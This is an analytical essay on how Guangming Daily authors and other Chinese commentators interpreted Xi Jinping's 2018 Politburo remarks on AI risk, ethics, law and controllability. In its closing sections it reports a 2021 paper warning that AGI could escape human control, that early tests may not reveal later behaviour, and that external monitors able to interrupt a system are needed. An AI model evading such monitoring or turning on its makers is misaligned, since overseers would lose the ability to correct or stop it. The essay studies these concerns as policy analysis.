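# Guangming Daily commentary on Xi Jinping's 2018 Politburo study session on AI

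## The 2018 study session and the newspaper

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the 25 senior officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, spent an afternoon studying artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, closed the meeting with a speech. Most of it concerned growth and technological competition, but he also asked officials to guard against the risks of AI, keep it "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), and develop law and ethics for it. Analysts still return to those few lines when they ask how seriously China's leadership takes AI safety. Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper that scholars and scientists read and write for, is one place where Chinese authors explain such official language to an educated public.

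### What a study session is for

The Politburo has held "collective study sessions" since December 2002, shortly after Hu Jintao took over the Party. Experts lecture, the members discuss, and the general secretary speaks last. In *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, Lu (2007) described the timetable under Hu: two lecturers with 40 minutes each, half an hour of discussion, and ten minutes for Hu to sum up. The Central Committee's Policy Research Office chose the topic, and a ministry assembled a team of researchers, who usually had three months to write the text. The lecturers then went through two or three full rehearsals in front of officials, who commented even on their volume and pacing. Party offices approved the text before the session.

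Sessions like this one brief the leadership, but Lu found that they had several other uses, including building consensus at the top and showing lower officials what the centre cares about. Staff of the Party's General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions did more to help carry out policy than to improve decisions. Lu also noticed that people outside the leadership could treat a session as an endorsement of something they already wanted. For example, a law professor who favours AI legislation could cite Xi's call for it.

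Under Xi the topics became more technical. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, counted 151 sessions up to June 2021, 74 of them under Xi, including sessions on big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology. Ministry officials often study the general secretary's speech afterwards, and policy documents can cite it. Hart gives the example of government guidance on blockchain from June 2021, which cited Xi's speech at a session in October 2019. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), from the East Asian Institute at the National University of Singapore, describes the sessions under Xi as increasingly a matter of "policy signalling or political charade", with less real learning. If the sessions are mainly for signalling, their published wording matters more and what members learned from the lecture matters less.

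### The session of 31 October 2018

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture. Gao also sat on the expert committee advising the government on its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, had released the plan in July 2017, fifteen months before the session. The session was still the first time Xi had gathered the Politburo to study AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*.

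The fullest public account of the session is the readout by Xinhua, the official news agency. It paraphrases Xi at length but mentions Gao's lecture in only one sentence, without describing its content. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, translated the readout into English as *Translation* (2018).

Xi began with international competition, calling AI a strategic technology and its faster development a way for China to gain the initiative in global science. He then turned to core technologies, asking for basic research, more trained people, and critical technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". In a long passage on industry, he said AI should raise productivity, upgrade manufacturing and open new areas of growth. The last long paragraph covered people's livelihoods and what Chinese officials call social governance, the state's management of society.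 Xi wanted more AI in schools, hospitals, elder care and housing, and in government decision-making, smart cities and public security.

Xi turned to risk only after this. In one sentence, he called for stronger "analysis and prevention of potential risks", for protecting the people's interests and national security, and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" in DigiChina's translation. In the next, he called for disciplines to work together, for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and ethical norms that "ensure the healthy development of AI". He then told officials to study the technology and increase policy support for it.

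The two sentences take up about 75 of more than 1,100 words in the English version. They mention no particular risk, responsible agency or deadline. According to the second, the laws and norms are meant to secure the development of AI, provided that it is "healthy". Writers can cite this in support of restraint by stressing "healthy", or in support of growth by stressing "development".

Their position also matters, because a few lines earlier in the same paragraph Xi had called for the "deep application" of AI in public security. The 2017 plan, translated by DigiChina in *Full Translation* (2017), shows how much this could cover. In its section on public security, the State Council asks for video analysis, biometric identification and police products for criminal investigation and counter-terrorism, as well as food inspection and earthquake warning. Elsewhere it says AI can follow "group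 cognition and psychological changes" and is irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. The plan says AI may violate privacy, but the readout does not mention privacy.

English-language readers of the official press could easily have missed all of this. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), the report in the state newspaper China Daily, covers growth, core technologies and talent but leaves out risk, law and ethics.

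### How much of it was new

Very little of Xi's language on governance was new. The State Council had already promised in its 2017 plan to minimise risk and to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The plan also called for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical frameworks to ensure healthy development, in nearly the same words that Xi used the following year.

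The plan was much more specific. It called for work on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system that would trace harm back to those responsible. It also called for early rules on self-driving vehicles and service robots, a code of conduct for designers of AI products, and regulation that would hold people to account for a system's design as well as supervise its use. The first ethical norms and regulations in some areas were due by 2020, an initial body of law and a capacity for "AI security assessment and control" by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. Among the risks, the State Council gave priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

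Xi had also raised these subjects six weeks before the session, in a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) reports that he named law, security, employment, ethics and governance as fields in which AI raised new issues, and called for international cooperation on them. The readout of 31 October doesn't mention job losses or cooperation with other countries. The difference in audience probably explains some of this, since the letter went to a conference with foreign delegates and the speech to the Party's own leadership.

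The session gave these phrases more authority. They had already appeared in a cabinet plan, but now the general secretary had spoken them to the Politburo, in a text that officials across the country would study. That made them considerably more useful to a commentator, even if the policy had not changed.

### Safe or secure, and controllable by whom

The first word of the slogan, 安全 (*anquan*), can mean safety or security. DigiChina chose "safe" when translating the plan in 2017 and "secure" for the readout in 2018. In a note in DigiChina's *Forum*, a later collection of expert comments, an editor accepts either and says that the right choice depends on context. In English, AI safety usually concerns systems that cause harm through error or unintended behaviour, while security suggests attackers or threats to the state. The Chinese word doesn't make this distinction, so Chinese authors can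 write about both without choosing. The readout sentence that contains the slogan also uses the word in 国家安全, "national security".

A set of legal guidelines from August 2019 shows how broadly the word can be used. The translator, who worked for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used "security" throughout the English version. The guidelines list software flaws, vulnerability to hackers, designers' biases, and opaque "black box" algorithms that could lead to a loss of control over the technology under the heading "algorithm security". An English reader who took the heading to mean cybersecurity would miss most of these problems.

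"Controllable" (可控) has a different problem, because the slogan does not specify what is controlled or by whom. It could mean that people can understand and correct AI systems, that the state can stop companies and individuals from misusing AI, or that China can obtain chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. Chinese officials have a separate phrase for the last idea, 自主可控, which combines a word for independence with "controllable". DigiChina explains it as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies.

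The South China Morning Post interpreted Xi's speech mainly in the supply sense. Its headline describes him as urging China to "develop and control" AI, and the article quotes the Beijing commentator Zhang Lifan on Xi's belief in self-reliance. That reading is fair for the passage on core technologies but fits the sentence on risk less well. There, "controllable" appears beside "reliable" and follows a call to prevent risks from AI development, so it seems more likely to refer to how systems behave and how people use them. The supply reading remains possible because the sentence also mentions national security.

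The grammar has also shifted over time. In the Chinese text of the State Council's 2017 plan, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知*, the three words modify the *development* of AI (安全、可靠、可控发展), which suggests oversight of a whole field. In the 2018 readout they describe AI itself. They also do so in *新一代人工智能治理原则*, a set of principles that the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, a government-appointed expert committee, issued in June 2019; "safe and controllable" (安全可控) is one of its eight headings. By 2023, in the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the words had become properties of AI technology that countries should keep improving, with fairness added as a fourth. This looks like a drift towards something an engineer could test, but it may not reflect a deliberate decision, since Chinese drafters reuse such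 phrases freely and none of these four documents defines them.

### Guangming Daily

Near the end of its 2017 plan, the State Council also instructed that traditional and new media be used to publicise progress in AI, to make its healthy development "a consensus in all of society", and to respond to the social, theoretical and legal challenges it might bring. Guangming Daily is well placed to address the theoretical and legal challenges.

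The China Democratic League, one of the small parties that exist alongside the Communist Party, founded Guangming Daily in June 1949. According to Lingua Sinica's profile of the paper, it was a favourite of intellectuals, and its contributors included the philosopher Feng Youlan and the novelist Ba Jin. During the 1957 Anti-Rightist Campaign, the authorities labelled 18 of its staff "rightists", including the editor-in-chief, Chu Anping. The Communist Party took direct control in 1982. The paper now belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and the Central Propaganda Department administers it.

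*Guangming Daily* covers education, science, culture and ideas. *Original Source*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that officials, academics and analysts write for the paper, and that government bodies, enterprises and state universities receive it widely. State Media Monitor's *Guangming Daily* (2023) classes it as state-controlled and puts its circulation at a fraction of what it was in the 1990s. An encyclopedia entry reproduced in Zdic's *光明日报*, whose tone is close to the paper's own publicity, claims a circulation of more than a million copies. Neither estimate shows how many people read the paper by choice.

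How much a text in Guangming Daily reveals about the paper depends on the kind of text. When the paper reprints a readout, the wording is Xinhua's, and the editors decide only whether and where to print it.

A commentator article (评论员文章) is published under the newspaper's own name and is the nearest thing to an institutional position. The most famous article of a related type is "Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which Guangming Daily ran in May 1978 under the label "specially invited commentator". It began as an essay by Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher, and helped Deng Xiaoping's side prevail over Mao's chosen successor. Such a label therefore indicates how much authority the paper is giving a piece, and it may conceal who wrote it.

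Signed articles are more varied. Xi himself published one in 2005, when he was Party secretary of Zhejiang province. Most scholars are published through more ordinary routes, such as the National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science's call for contributions, *国家社科基金”专刊、专栏征稿启事* (2012), which invited researchers with state grants and other experts to submit 2,000 to 3,000 characters in plain language with a clear point of view. In *Building socialism with Chinese characteristics*, the Wuhan University jurist Zeng (2018) follows a common pattern, opening with a speech by Xi on philosophy and social science and then turning to his own field, international law. Authors open with such a quotation partly as a courtesy and partly to license what follows. An author's own view is more likely to show in the problems he then picks and what he wants done about them. The paper judges such views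 fit to print without necessarily agreeing with them.

The last kind is a post on Guangming Online (光明网), the paper's web portal. In *网络科普“三贴近”的有益探索*, the portal's chief editor, Yang (2016), wrote that it follows the propaganda plans of the Party centre and of Guangming Daily, including when it aggregates news from elsewhere. The portal is therefore a fair guide to what is permissible, but not every text on it is the newspaper's work. For example, the 2019 guidelines that CSET translated were attached to a Guangming Online article, but they were unsigned and came from a legal forum at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

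## What Guangming Daily's authors wrote about risk, ethics and law

Web searches found no Guangming Daily article about the session published between November 2018 and the end of 2019, but they cover the paper's own site so poorly that it may well have printed some. The five texts they did find are a set of conference guidelines from 2019, an article from 2024 and three pieces from September and October 2026. Only one quotes the 2018 readout. The other four are evidence of how authors in the paper or on its portal treat risk, ethics and law, but not of how the paper received Xi's speech.

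### Tracing a quotation to the session

The text that quotes the readout is *向善而行* (2026), a video talk on Guangming Online's theory channel by Lu Di, an associate researcher at a state laboratory for media research at the Communication University of China. Early in the talk, Lu quotes Xi as calling for stronger "analysis and prevention of potential risks" in AI development. Lu does not name the occasion, but the Chinese wording matches the 2018 readout.

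Most other borrowings are harder to date, because Xi has repeated himself. On 17 July 2026, opening the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, he again called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". This time he compared it to a *qianlima* (千里马), the horse of Chinese legend that covers a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) is a commentary on that comparison. At a second Politburo session on AI, in April 2025, Xi called for new laws and for monitoring of technological risk, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). So an author who now uses the slogan, or mentions "the study session", may well be referring to a later speech.

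*人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2021), a journal article on AI ethics, cites the 2017 plan and then Xi's 2018 remarks to the Politburo. The two signed articles that Guangming Daily printed in autumn 2026 take their quotations from the July speech instead. Jiang Yong, a lecturer at Nanjing Normal University's School of Marxism, published *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* (2026), on the ethics of AI governance, on 11 September. Fang Hongqing, a philosophy professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, published *如何让人工智能可信？* (2026), on how to make AI trustworthy, on 19 October.

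The 2024 article lists the same five features of AI that Xi named in 2018, but Xi was repeating the State Council's 2017 plan, so the list can't show that the author had the session in mind. Chinascope, an English-language site that summarises Chinese media, gives the list in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security Governance*: deep learning, cross-domain integration, human-machine collaboration, open collective intelligence and autonomous control. "Autonomous control" is easy to misread. The plan's term is 自主操控, which refers to machines that operate themselves, not 自主可控, the official phrase for technological independence.

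### Risk control as a condition of development

Lu Di, Jiang and Fang all treat controlling AI's risks as a way to help AI develop. The 2018 sentence, as quoted, is only a call for work on risk, but Lu Di says it reveals the "dialectical relationship" between development and safety and points the way to healthy and orderly growth. Jiang draws the same conclusion from Xi's comparison with a horse, and adds that design and use must always follow law and ethical norms. Xinhua had already warned, in its commentary on the comparison, that a horse without reins may turn wild and escape its rider.

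Of the three, only Fang gives an argument for the connection. Fang points out that people who use a capable system can't recheck all of its work. A doctor who passes scans to an AI system, or a driver who lets the car judge the road, relies on the system's abilities when deciding what to do. They can reasonably do this only after thorough testing has shown what the system does well and under which conditions. Without such testing, the technology won't be used in the work where it would be most useful. Fang therefore denies that trustworthiness is an external restriction on AI, and expects countries and companies to compete over trust as well as over models and computing power.

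The argument is sound but limited, because it depends on unsafe systems losing people's trust, and some won't. A system can please its users while harming others, or while causing harm that takes years to appear. In those cases, an appeal to development gives its owner no reason to restrict it. Fang partly answers this problem by saying that a system is not trustworthy if its use violates basic ethical norms, even if it can do the task reliably. That standard doesn't depend on growth. Fang also asks what level of ability a system must reach before it may enter a given field, which implies that some systems would have to wait. Both limits apply to the use of AI, and Fang does not discuss whether anyone should refrain from building a system.

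Fang also gives "controllable" a fairly concrete meaning, one an engineer could work with more easily than anything in the readout. He wants continuous testing, evaluation and calibration, especially in high-risk fields, so that the range of a system's abilities becomes clear and controllable. A program that reads scans well may diagnose poorly, and a hospital needs to know the limits of each ability.

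Lu Di's talk focuses on controlling AI through institutions. Lu Di names four supports for beneficial AI: rules that limit what the technology may do, technical safeguards, industries that apply the rules, and human welfare as the overall purpose. If any one is missing, Lu Di says, innovation may go in the wrong direction. The examples come from Anhui province, which has issued an action plan, set up a provincial AI ethics committee and created a procedure for joint ethics review. Organisations there have also helped write AI safety standards and build protective platforms.

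These are real measures, but Lu Di mentions no product that the committee rejected or changed. Criticism was unlikely in this setting, since Guangming Online produced the series to tell stories of innovation in Anhui, and the credits thank the internet regulators of the province and two of its cities. The talk suggests that a provincial government wants to be seen regulating AI, but it is weak evidence that the regulation restrains anyone.

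The 2024 article fits this group only under a different meaning of "security". Its subject is "national cultural security", and AI appears in it mostly as an instrument of control. According to Chinascope's summary, the author recommends using AI to analyse large amounts of data, monitor in real time and spot risks in how culture spreads online. The author also writes that by the end of 2023, AI systems in China could monitor and analyse about 100,000 pieces of sensitive information related to cultural security every day, and that about 80 per cent received timely processing. Chinascope does not explain where the numbers come from or whether "processing" means deletion.

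Lu Di and the 2024 article could both cite Xi's sentence on risk, because it mentions the people's interests and national security together. But Lu Di asks how people can keep AI under control, while the 2024 article discusses how the state can use AI to monitor information. An AI system that did this monitoring perfectly might still be a danger to the people it monitors, which Chinascope's summary doesn't mention.

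### Ethical norms for developers and users

Jiang argues most fully that the problem is ethical. Jiang starts from Marx, who wrote that human beings know how to apply an "inherent standard" to what they make. Jiang takes this standard to mean value judgement and moral choice, which machines lack. They can imitate human thinking but have no purposes of their own, so AI remains a tool whose value comes from the human needs it serves. Jiang worries that people will stop exercising their own judgement as the tool improves. The first remedies are therefore educational and cultural: teaching critical thinking, and encouraging people to think independently and disagree.

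When algorithms are used in court cases, medical diagnosis or the allocation of resources, Jiang wants humans to make the final decision and treat the algorithm's output only as a reference. For tutoring and public services, Jiang wants strict ethical review of algorithms. Jiang also links the technical problems of black-box algorithms, biased data and decisions nobody can explain to the rights to be informed, to be treated fairly and to obtain a remedy. This is more specific than the readout, which mentions no rights.

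Fang's description of trust shows why Jiang's rule is hard to apply. If a doctor relies on a tested system because rechecking every scan would defeat the purpose, the doctor's "final decision" may be only a signature, and the algorithm's output a reference in name only. Staff at a court or welfare office with a heavy caseload would also be tempted to skip the checks. Fang doesn't raise this as an objection to Jiang, but does ask which powers of judgement users must keep and when a person must step back in, which Jiang's rule leaves open. A defender of Jiang could reply that the rule is meant for decisions about basic rights, where slow, repetitive checking is worthwhile. That is reasonable for a criminal sentence, but less obviously so for a scan, because a slower diagnosis can also hurt the patient.

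The two authors differ on what norms are for. Discussions of trustworthy AI usually list requirements such as safety, fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Fang accepts these requirements but objects that a list doesn't explain why they make AI trustworthy or how they relate to each other. Fang derives them from two conditions, competence and commitment. Competence is the ability to do a particular task reliably within known limits. Commitment refers to the expectations that designers, developers, deployers and social role attach to the system, rather than a promise made by the machine. A self-driving car is expected to drive safely, and a public chatbot is expected to be useful and harmless and not to mislead. Trustworthiness requires competence and commitment to match, so that nobody advertises a system for work it can't do or uses a real ability illegitimately.

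Fang's scheme is better than a list because it can be used to identify failures. For example, a company that sells a scan reader as a diagnostician has promised more than the system can deliver, even if the system is accurate, private and well documented. Fang says less about who decides which commitments are legitimate.

Lu Di faces the same difficulty with "value alignment" (价值对齐), a term that was not in the 2018 readout. Lu Di defines it as keeping AI's outputs and actions consistent with the ethical values of human society, and calls it a technical problem and an even harder problem of global governance. As a solution, Lu Di proposes consultation among different civilisations. Jiang similarly warns against imposing one side's values "in the name of technical standards". But when discussing Anhui, Lu Di says companies build "mainstream values" into their products, a term that in Chinese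 official usage generally means the values the Party promotes. Lu Di therefore wants room for several sets of values between countries but, in the talk, mentions only one set within China.

Fang's article takes a similar turn at the end, where Fang lists technological monopoly, misuse of AI and overly broad use of the concept of security among the things countries should jointly oppose. Chinese officials usually make the last complaint about American export controls. It would apply equally to a concept of cultural security that covers 100,000 items a day, though Fang raises it only in connection with global governance.

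### Law and liability

Jiang and Fang both want more than good intentions. Jiang writes that an ethical principle will hardly restrain anyone until it becomes a rule that people can apply, check and enforce, with set rights and duties for developers, deployers and users. Neither author proposes a statute. The best text connected with the newspaper for legal detail is an older conference document, WAIC's *AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* (2019), which Guangming Online carried ten months after the session. The guidelines mention neither Xi nor the Politburo, but they pair dangers with legal remedies in five areas.

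| Area | Dangers | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Technical flaws, designers' biases, black boxes | Testing of key applications; explainable systems; supervision by government and industry |
| Data | Hidden collection of personal details, theft and tampering, poor or contaminated datasets | Stricter data laws with graded rules; research on AI that needs less data |
| Intellectual property | Copying of algorithms, unclear ownership of data and of AI-made works | Broader patents; clearer data ownership; protection for qualifying works |
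| Jobs and income | Mass replacement of workers, shortages of new skills, wider inequality | Supervision of job replacement; retraining; redistribution |
| Liability | Many possible defendants, causes that are hard to separate | Liability shared by degree of fault; insurance for unforeseeable hazards |

The remedies on intellectual property have little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. They mainly protect AI companies from copying and would make patents faster to obtain. The chapter on jobs, by contrast, is about harm to workers. The drafters expected AI to replace professional and skilled work as well as routine labour, and wanted the state to supervise the replacement to keep it "orderly". Companies could still earn large profits from AI, but redistribution would help workers in the industries it hit hardest.

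The rules on liability are the most developed part. WAIC's drafters held that AI products are tools and can't be legal persons "in this age of weak artificial intelligence". Responsibility therefore falls on designers, producers, operators and users. Those at fault share liability according to their degree of fault. If a hacker causes the damage, the hacker is responsible. If the harm comes from a hazard that nobody could have predicted early in development, insurance or a similar mechanism spreads the cost.

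Fault is an attractive basis for liability because it leaves careful developers free to experiment, and the insurance provision allows victims to be compensated when nobody was careless. But fault would be hard to prove. Earlier in the same document, the drafters warn that developers find it increasingly hard to explain how their algorithms reach decisions. An injured person would have even less chance of showing that the designer, and not the operator, made the mistake. The drafters' demand for explainable systems would help if engineers could meet it. Otherwise many cases would come down to whether the hazard was unforeseeable, and a company would have good reason to claim that it was.

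The drafters also list future AI systems with "self-learning" and "self-awareness" among the possible causes of harm, but their answer to the question of legal personality covers only weak AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Jiang, writing seven years later, rules out self-awareness in a tool altogether. Fang takes a middle position and calls AI a "quasi-agent", which can carry out some actions fairly independently but is not a full moral agent. People remain responsible under that classification. A doctor can hand over the reading of scans but not responsibility for the diagnosis, and a public body can't escape its duties by saying that the algorithm decided.

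Fang also objects to blaming only the last person who used the system. Fang argues that responsibility should follow what each party can actually do: developers design and test, companies decide where to deploy, professionals decide how to use the result, and regulators judge the risk for society. The 2019 drafters would probably have agreed about the first three, but they did not include regulators among those who might be liable. Fang asks what responsibility regulators should bear when a system causes harm, but leaves the question open. The question is notable in a Party newspaper because in China the regulator is the state.

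## What the commentary can show about Chinese views of AI safety

Fang could interpret "controllable" as a matter of testing because no official text had defined the word. There is no agreement on what Xi himself meant by it in 2018. A scholar who explains such language in a Party newspaper also may not be giving his own opinion.

### What the phrase referred to in 2018

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the slogan "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He wrote that senior leaders had used it for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. He makes this point in one sentence and doesn't analyse a particular speech, but the 2018 readout offers some support, since national security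 appears in the same sentence as the slogan. He also cites an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which suggests that making AI secure could mean building more of it.

The main evidence that Chinese leaders worried about more than foreign threats is the next sentence of the readout, where Xi asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues. They would have had little reason to ask for that otherwise. Scholars writing outside Guangming Daily emphasized this sentence.

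Zhang, Zhang and Tan, two AI researchers and a law scholar, quote both sentences at the start of their 2021 article as proof that the state takes AI ethics seriously. They then list ten kinds of risk, most of them to the rights of individuals. Their first example is the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, which they blame on the company's decision to make rides more comfortable by having its system ignore obstacles that the software classed as leaves or plastic bags. They also discuss biased training data, credit scoring, algorithms that help decide who is detained before trial, and mass unemployment. National security comes up mainly in the ninth item, alongside data leaks, halted production lines and paralysed traffic. Tan was close to policy-making and had already lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on the social impact of AI (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials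 Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

Yang Xiujun (2024), in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, sorts Xi's statements on AI into four "views", on strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihood. Yang, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, puts the slogan under ethical norms rather than strategy. But Yang also warns that "hostile forces" can manipulate AI, and that recommendation algorithms can help spread neoliberalism and "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Yang treats this threat to ideology, like threats to privacy, as a result of weak ethical rules. The article doesn't separate ethics from state security, so it is unclear whether Yang understands the slogan as one or the other.

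The two articles appeared three and six years after the session, so they show how educated readers could use Xi's words, not what he intended. They do show that Sheehan's contrast between national security and the technical safety of advanced systems leaves out a wide range of ordinary harms, such as a car hitting someone or a bank wrongly refusing a loan. Xi's request for legal and ethical research fits those harms well. Sheehan's negative point holds up better, since neither article uses the slogan to discuss machines that escape human control, and Zhang, Zhang and Tan say that AI at its present stage should count as a tool.

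### How loss of control entered official language

Sheehan traces the idea of catastrophic risk through a series of official texts. In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a set of non-binding ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Over the following year the internet regulator issued China's first binding rules on AI, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The rules required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but these were meant to catch politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

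After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, senior scientists became more outspoken. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and probably China's most respected computer scientist, co-authored a paper in October 2023 that mentioned the possible extinction of humanity. That month, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a similar call for human control. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Sheehan is cautious about what the signature shows, because Chinese officials also feared being shut out of international rule-making.

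Sheehan gives more weight to a July 2024 decision of the Party's Central Committee, which called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The drafters put this clause in a subsection on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He infers that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The inference is reasonable, though the clause's placement is better evidence that the drafters didn't mean censorship than that they meant any particular danger. Later official commentary raised different concerns. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in People's Daily, the Central Committee's main newspaper, called for research on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

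Xi returned to the subject on 25 April 2025, at the second Politburo study session on AI. The first session had covered the current state and trends of AI, while the second covered its "development and supervision", with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to the readout translated by CSET, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. He told officials to speed up work on laws, regulations, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, none of which appear in the 2018 readout.

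The wording of this readout also bears on the older dispute. Xi used 自主可控, the phrase for technological independence, when he talked about chips and basic software. He used "safe, reliable and controllable" in the paragraph on risk, which doesn't mention national security. So by 2025 the drafters were dealing with sovereign control over technology separately. This can't prove what they meant in 2018, but it makes Sheehan's reading harder to apply to later uses of "safe, reliable and controllable".

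Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little was new. She noted that Xi had not mentioned large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the broad abilities of a human, and that the Politburo had chosen a lecturer known for older work on computer vision. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the session mainly as a response to American technology controls.

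Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, took a position between Singer's and Toner's. They thought the word "unprecedented" and the inclusion of a whole paragraph on safety were significant, but noted that similar monitoring mechanisms had already appeared in the 2021 ethical norms and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. They also pointed out that Xi had not described any concrete danger. They considered it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed risks from the most advanced systems.

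Wagner and Zhou's reading is the best supported. Singer's forecast depended on Xi's instructions quickly producing new rules, while Wagner and Zhou noted that the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Toner's point about missing topics is strong, but her point about the lecturer is weaker. Under Hu Jintao, at least, lecturers delivered a text that a team had prepared and Party offices had approved, so Zheng's specialism may be a poor guide to what the Politburo heard.

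Xi named loss of control as a danger fifteen months later, in his July 2026 speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He repeated the 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said their purpose was to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". MIRI, a California research institute that wants international limits on advanced AI, compiled these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had reason to choose encouraging ones. *Working together to advance AI for the positive*, an article on a provincial government website, reduces the same part of the speech to risk awareness and AI that is "secure and controllable".

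The change is still substantial. "Controllable" left open who would control AI, and Xi now says that humans must. He doesn't say which humans, so an engineer who works on shutdown mechanisms can quote him, and a government that wants more power over companies and their users can do so just as easily.

### Whether an article in a Party newspaper reveals its author's view

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent AI researchers, accepts that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some repeat a message on instruction. But it argues that experts have "considerable leeway" where the leadership has not yet settled on a clear opinion, and that what they choose to discuss publicly is then some indication of what they think.

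The same writer questions the experts' motives. Some may talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted scientists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Others have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who often warns about unsafe AI, is also chief scientist of a company that offers protection against it. The writer doubts that the statements are a show for foreigners, because most of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and weren't promoted abroad. That is a fair argument, but the statements could still be meant to show loyalty to superiors at home, which is the more likely problem in a Party newspaper.

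Logogram compares what people say with what they do where it can. Zhou Bowen says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and the Shanghai laboratory he directs publishes a lot of safety research. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but the Beijing academy he chairs has produced little safety research. Most of the people who write about AI ethics in Guangming Daily don't run laboratories, so Logogram can compare their articles only with what they have published elsewhere.

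Gao Wen, the lecturer at the 2018 session, shows how much the place of publication can matter. In 2021 he was the last of seven authors, including Huang, on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper in an engineering journal. As Sheehan describes it, they warned that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human thinking, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They also wrote that people can't infer an AGI's later reliability from its behaviour in early tests. If they are right, Fang's programme of testing and calibration would fail for the most dangerous systems. They proposed explicit limits on a system's actions, outside monitoring that could interrupt it, and ways of giving it human values. They also complained that Chinese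 universities and companies paid little attention to the problem.

The paper isn't strong. Logogram finds it confused, noting for example that it proposes developing human-like consciousness in machines in one section and treats consciousness as a source of danger in another. It has seven authors, so it is hard to know how much of the alarm was Gao's. The journal printed it in a special section on AI that is both 安全 and 自主可控, so its warning about uncontrollable machines appeared under a heading that also covered independence from foreign technology.

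Gao's later article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has a very different tone. People's Daily printed it on page 9 on 24 February 2025, in a column for the study of Xi Jinping Thought, so it is evidence about Party newspapers in general and not about Guangming Daily. Gao opens with two remarks by Xi from the 2018 session, both about AI as a driver of industry and a strategic opportunity. He recommends research, computing power, open-source models, applications and international exchange before he discusses ethics. In the ethics discussion, he lists data security, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and asks for AI development to be "safe and controllable" under flexible rules that leave room for growth.

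In 2021 Gao and his co-authors wrote about 强人工智能, "strong AI", and discussed how it might turn on its makers. In 2025 he used the same term when he said that whoever achieves the breakthrough first will lead future development. He didn't mention an intelligence explosion.

The purpose of the column probably explains this better than a change of mind does. The column is meant to help readers study Xi's statements, and readers used Gao's article that way. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the April readout on its list of required political reading for staff and students that May, and Gao's article on the optional list. Gao may still have changed his mind. Sheehan reports that in July 2024, at a conference where Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift towards safety research, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. But a distant danger can still be serious, and in the 2025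 article he describes the world as already moving from weak to strong AI.

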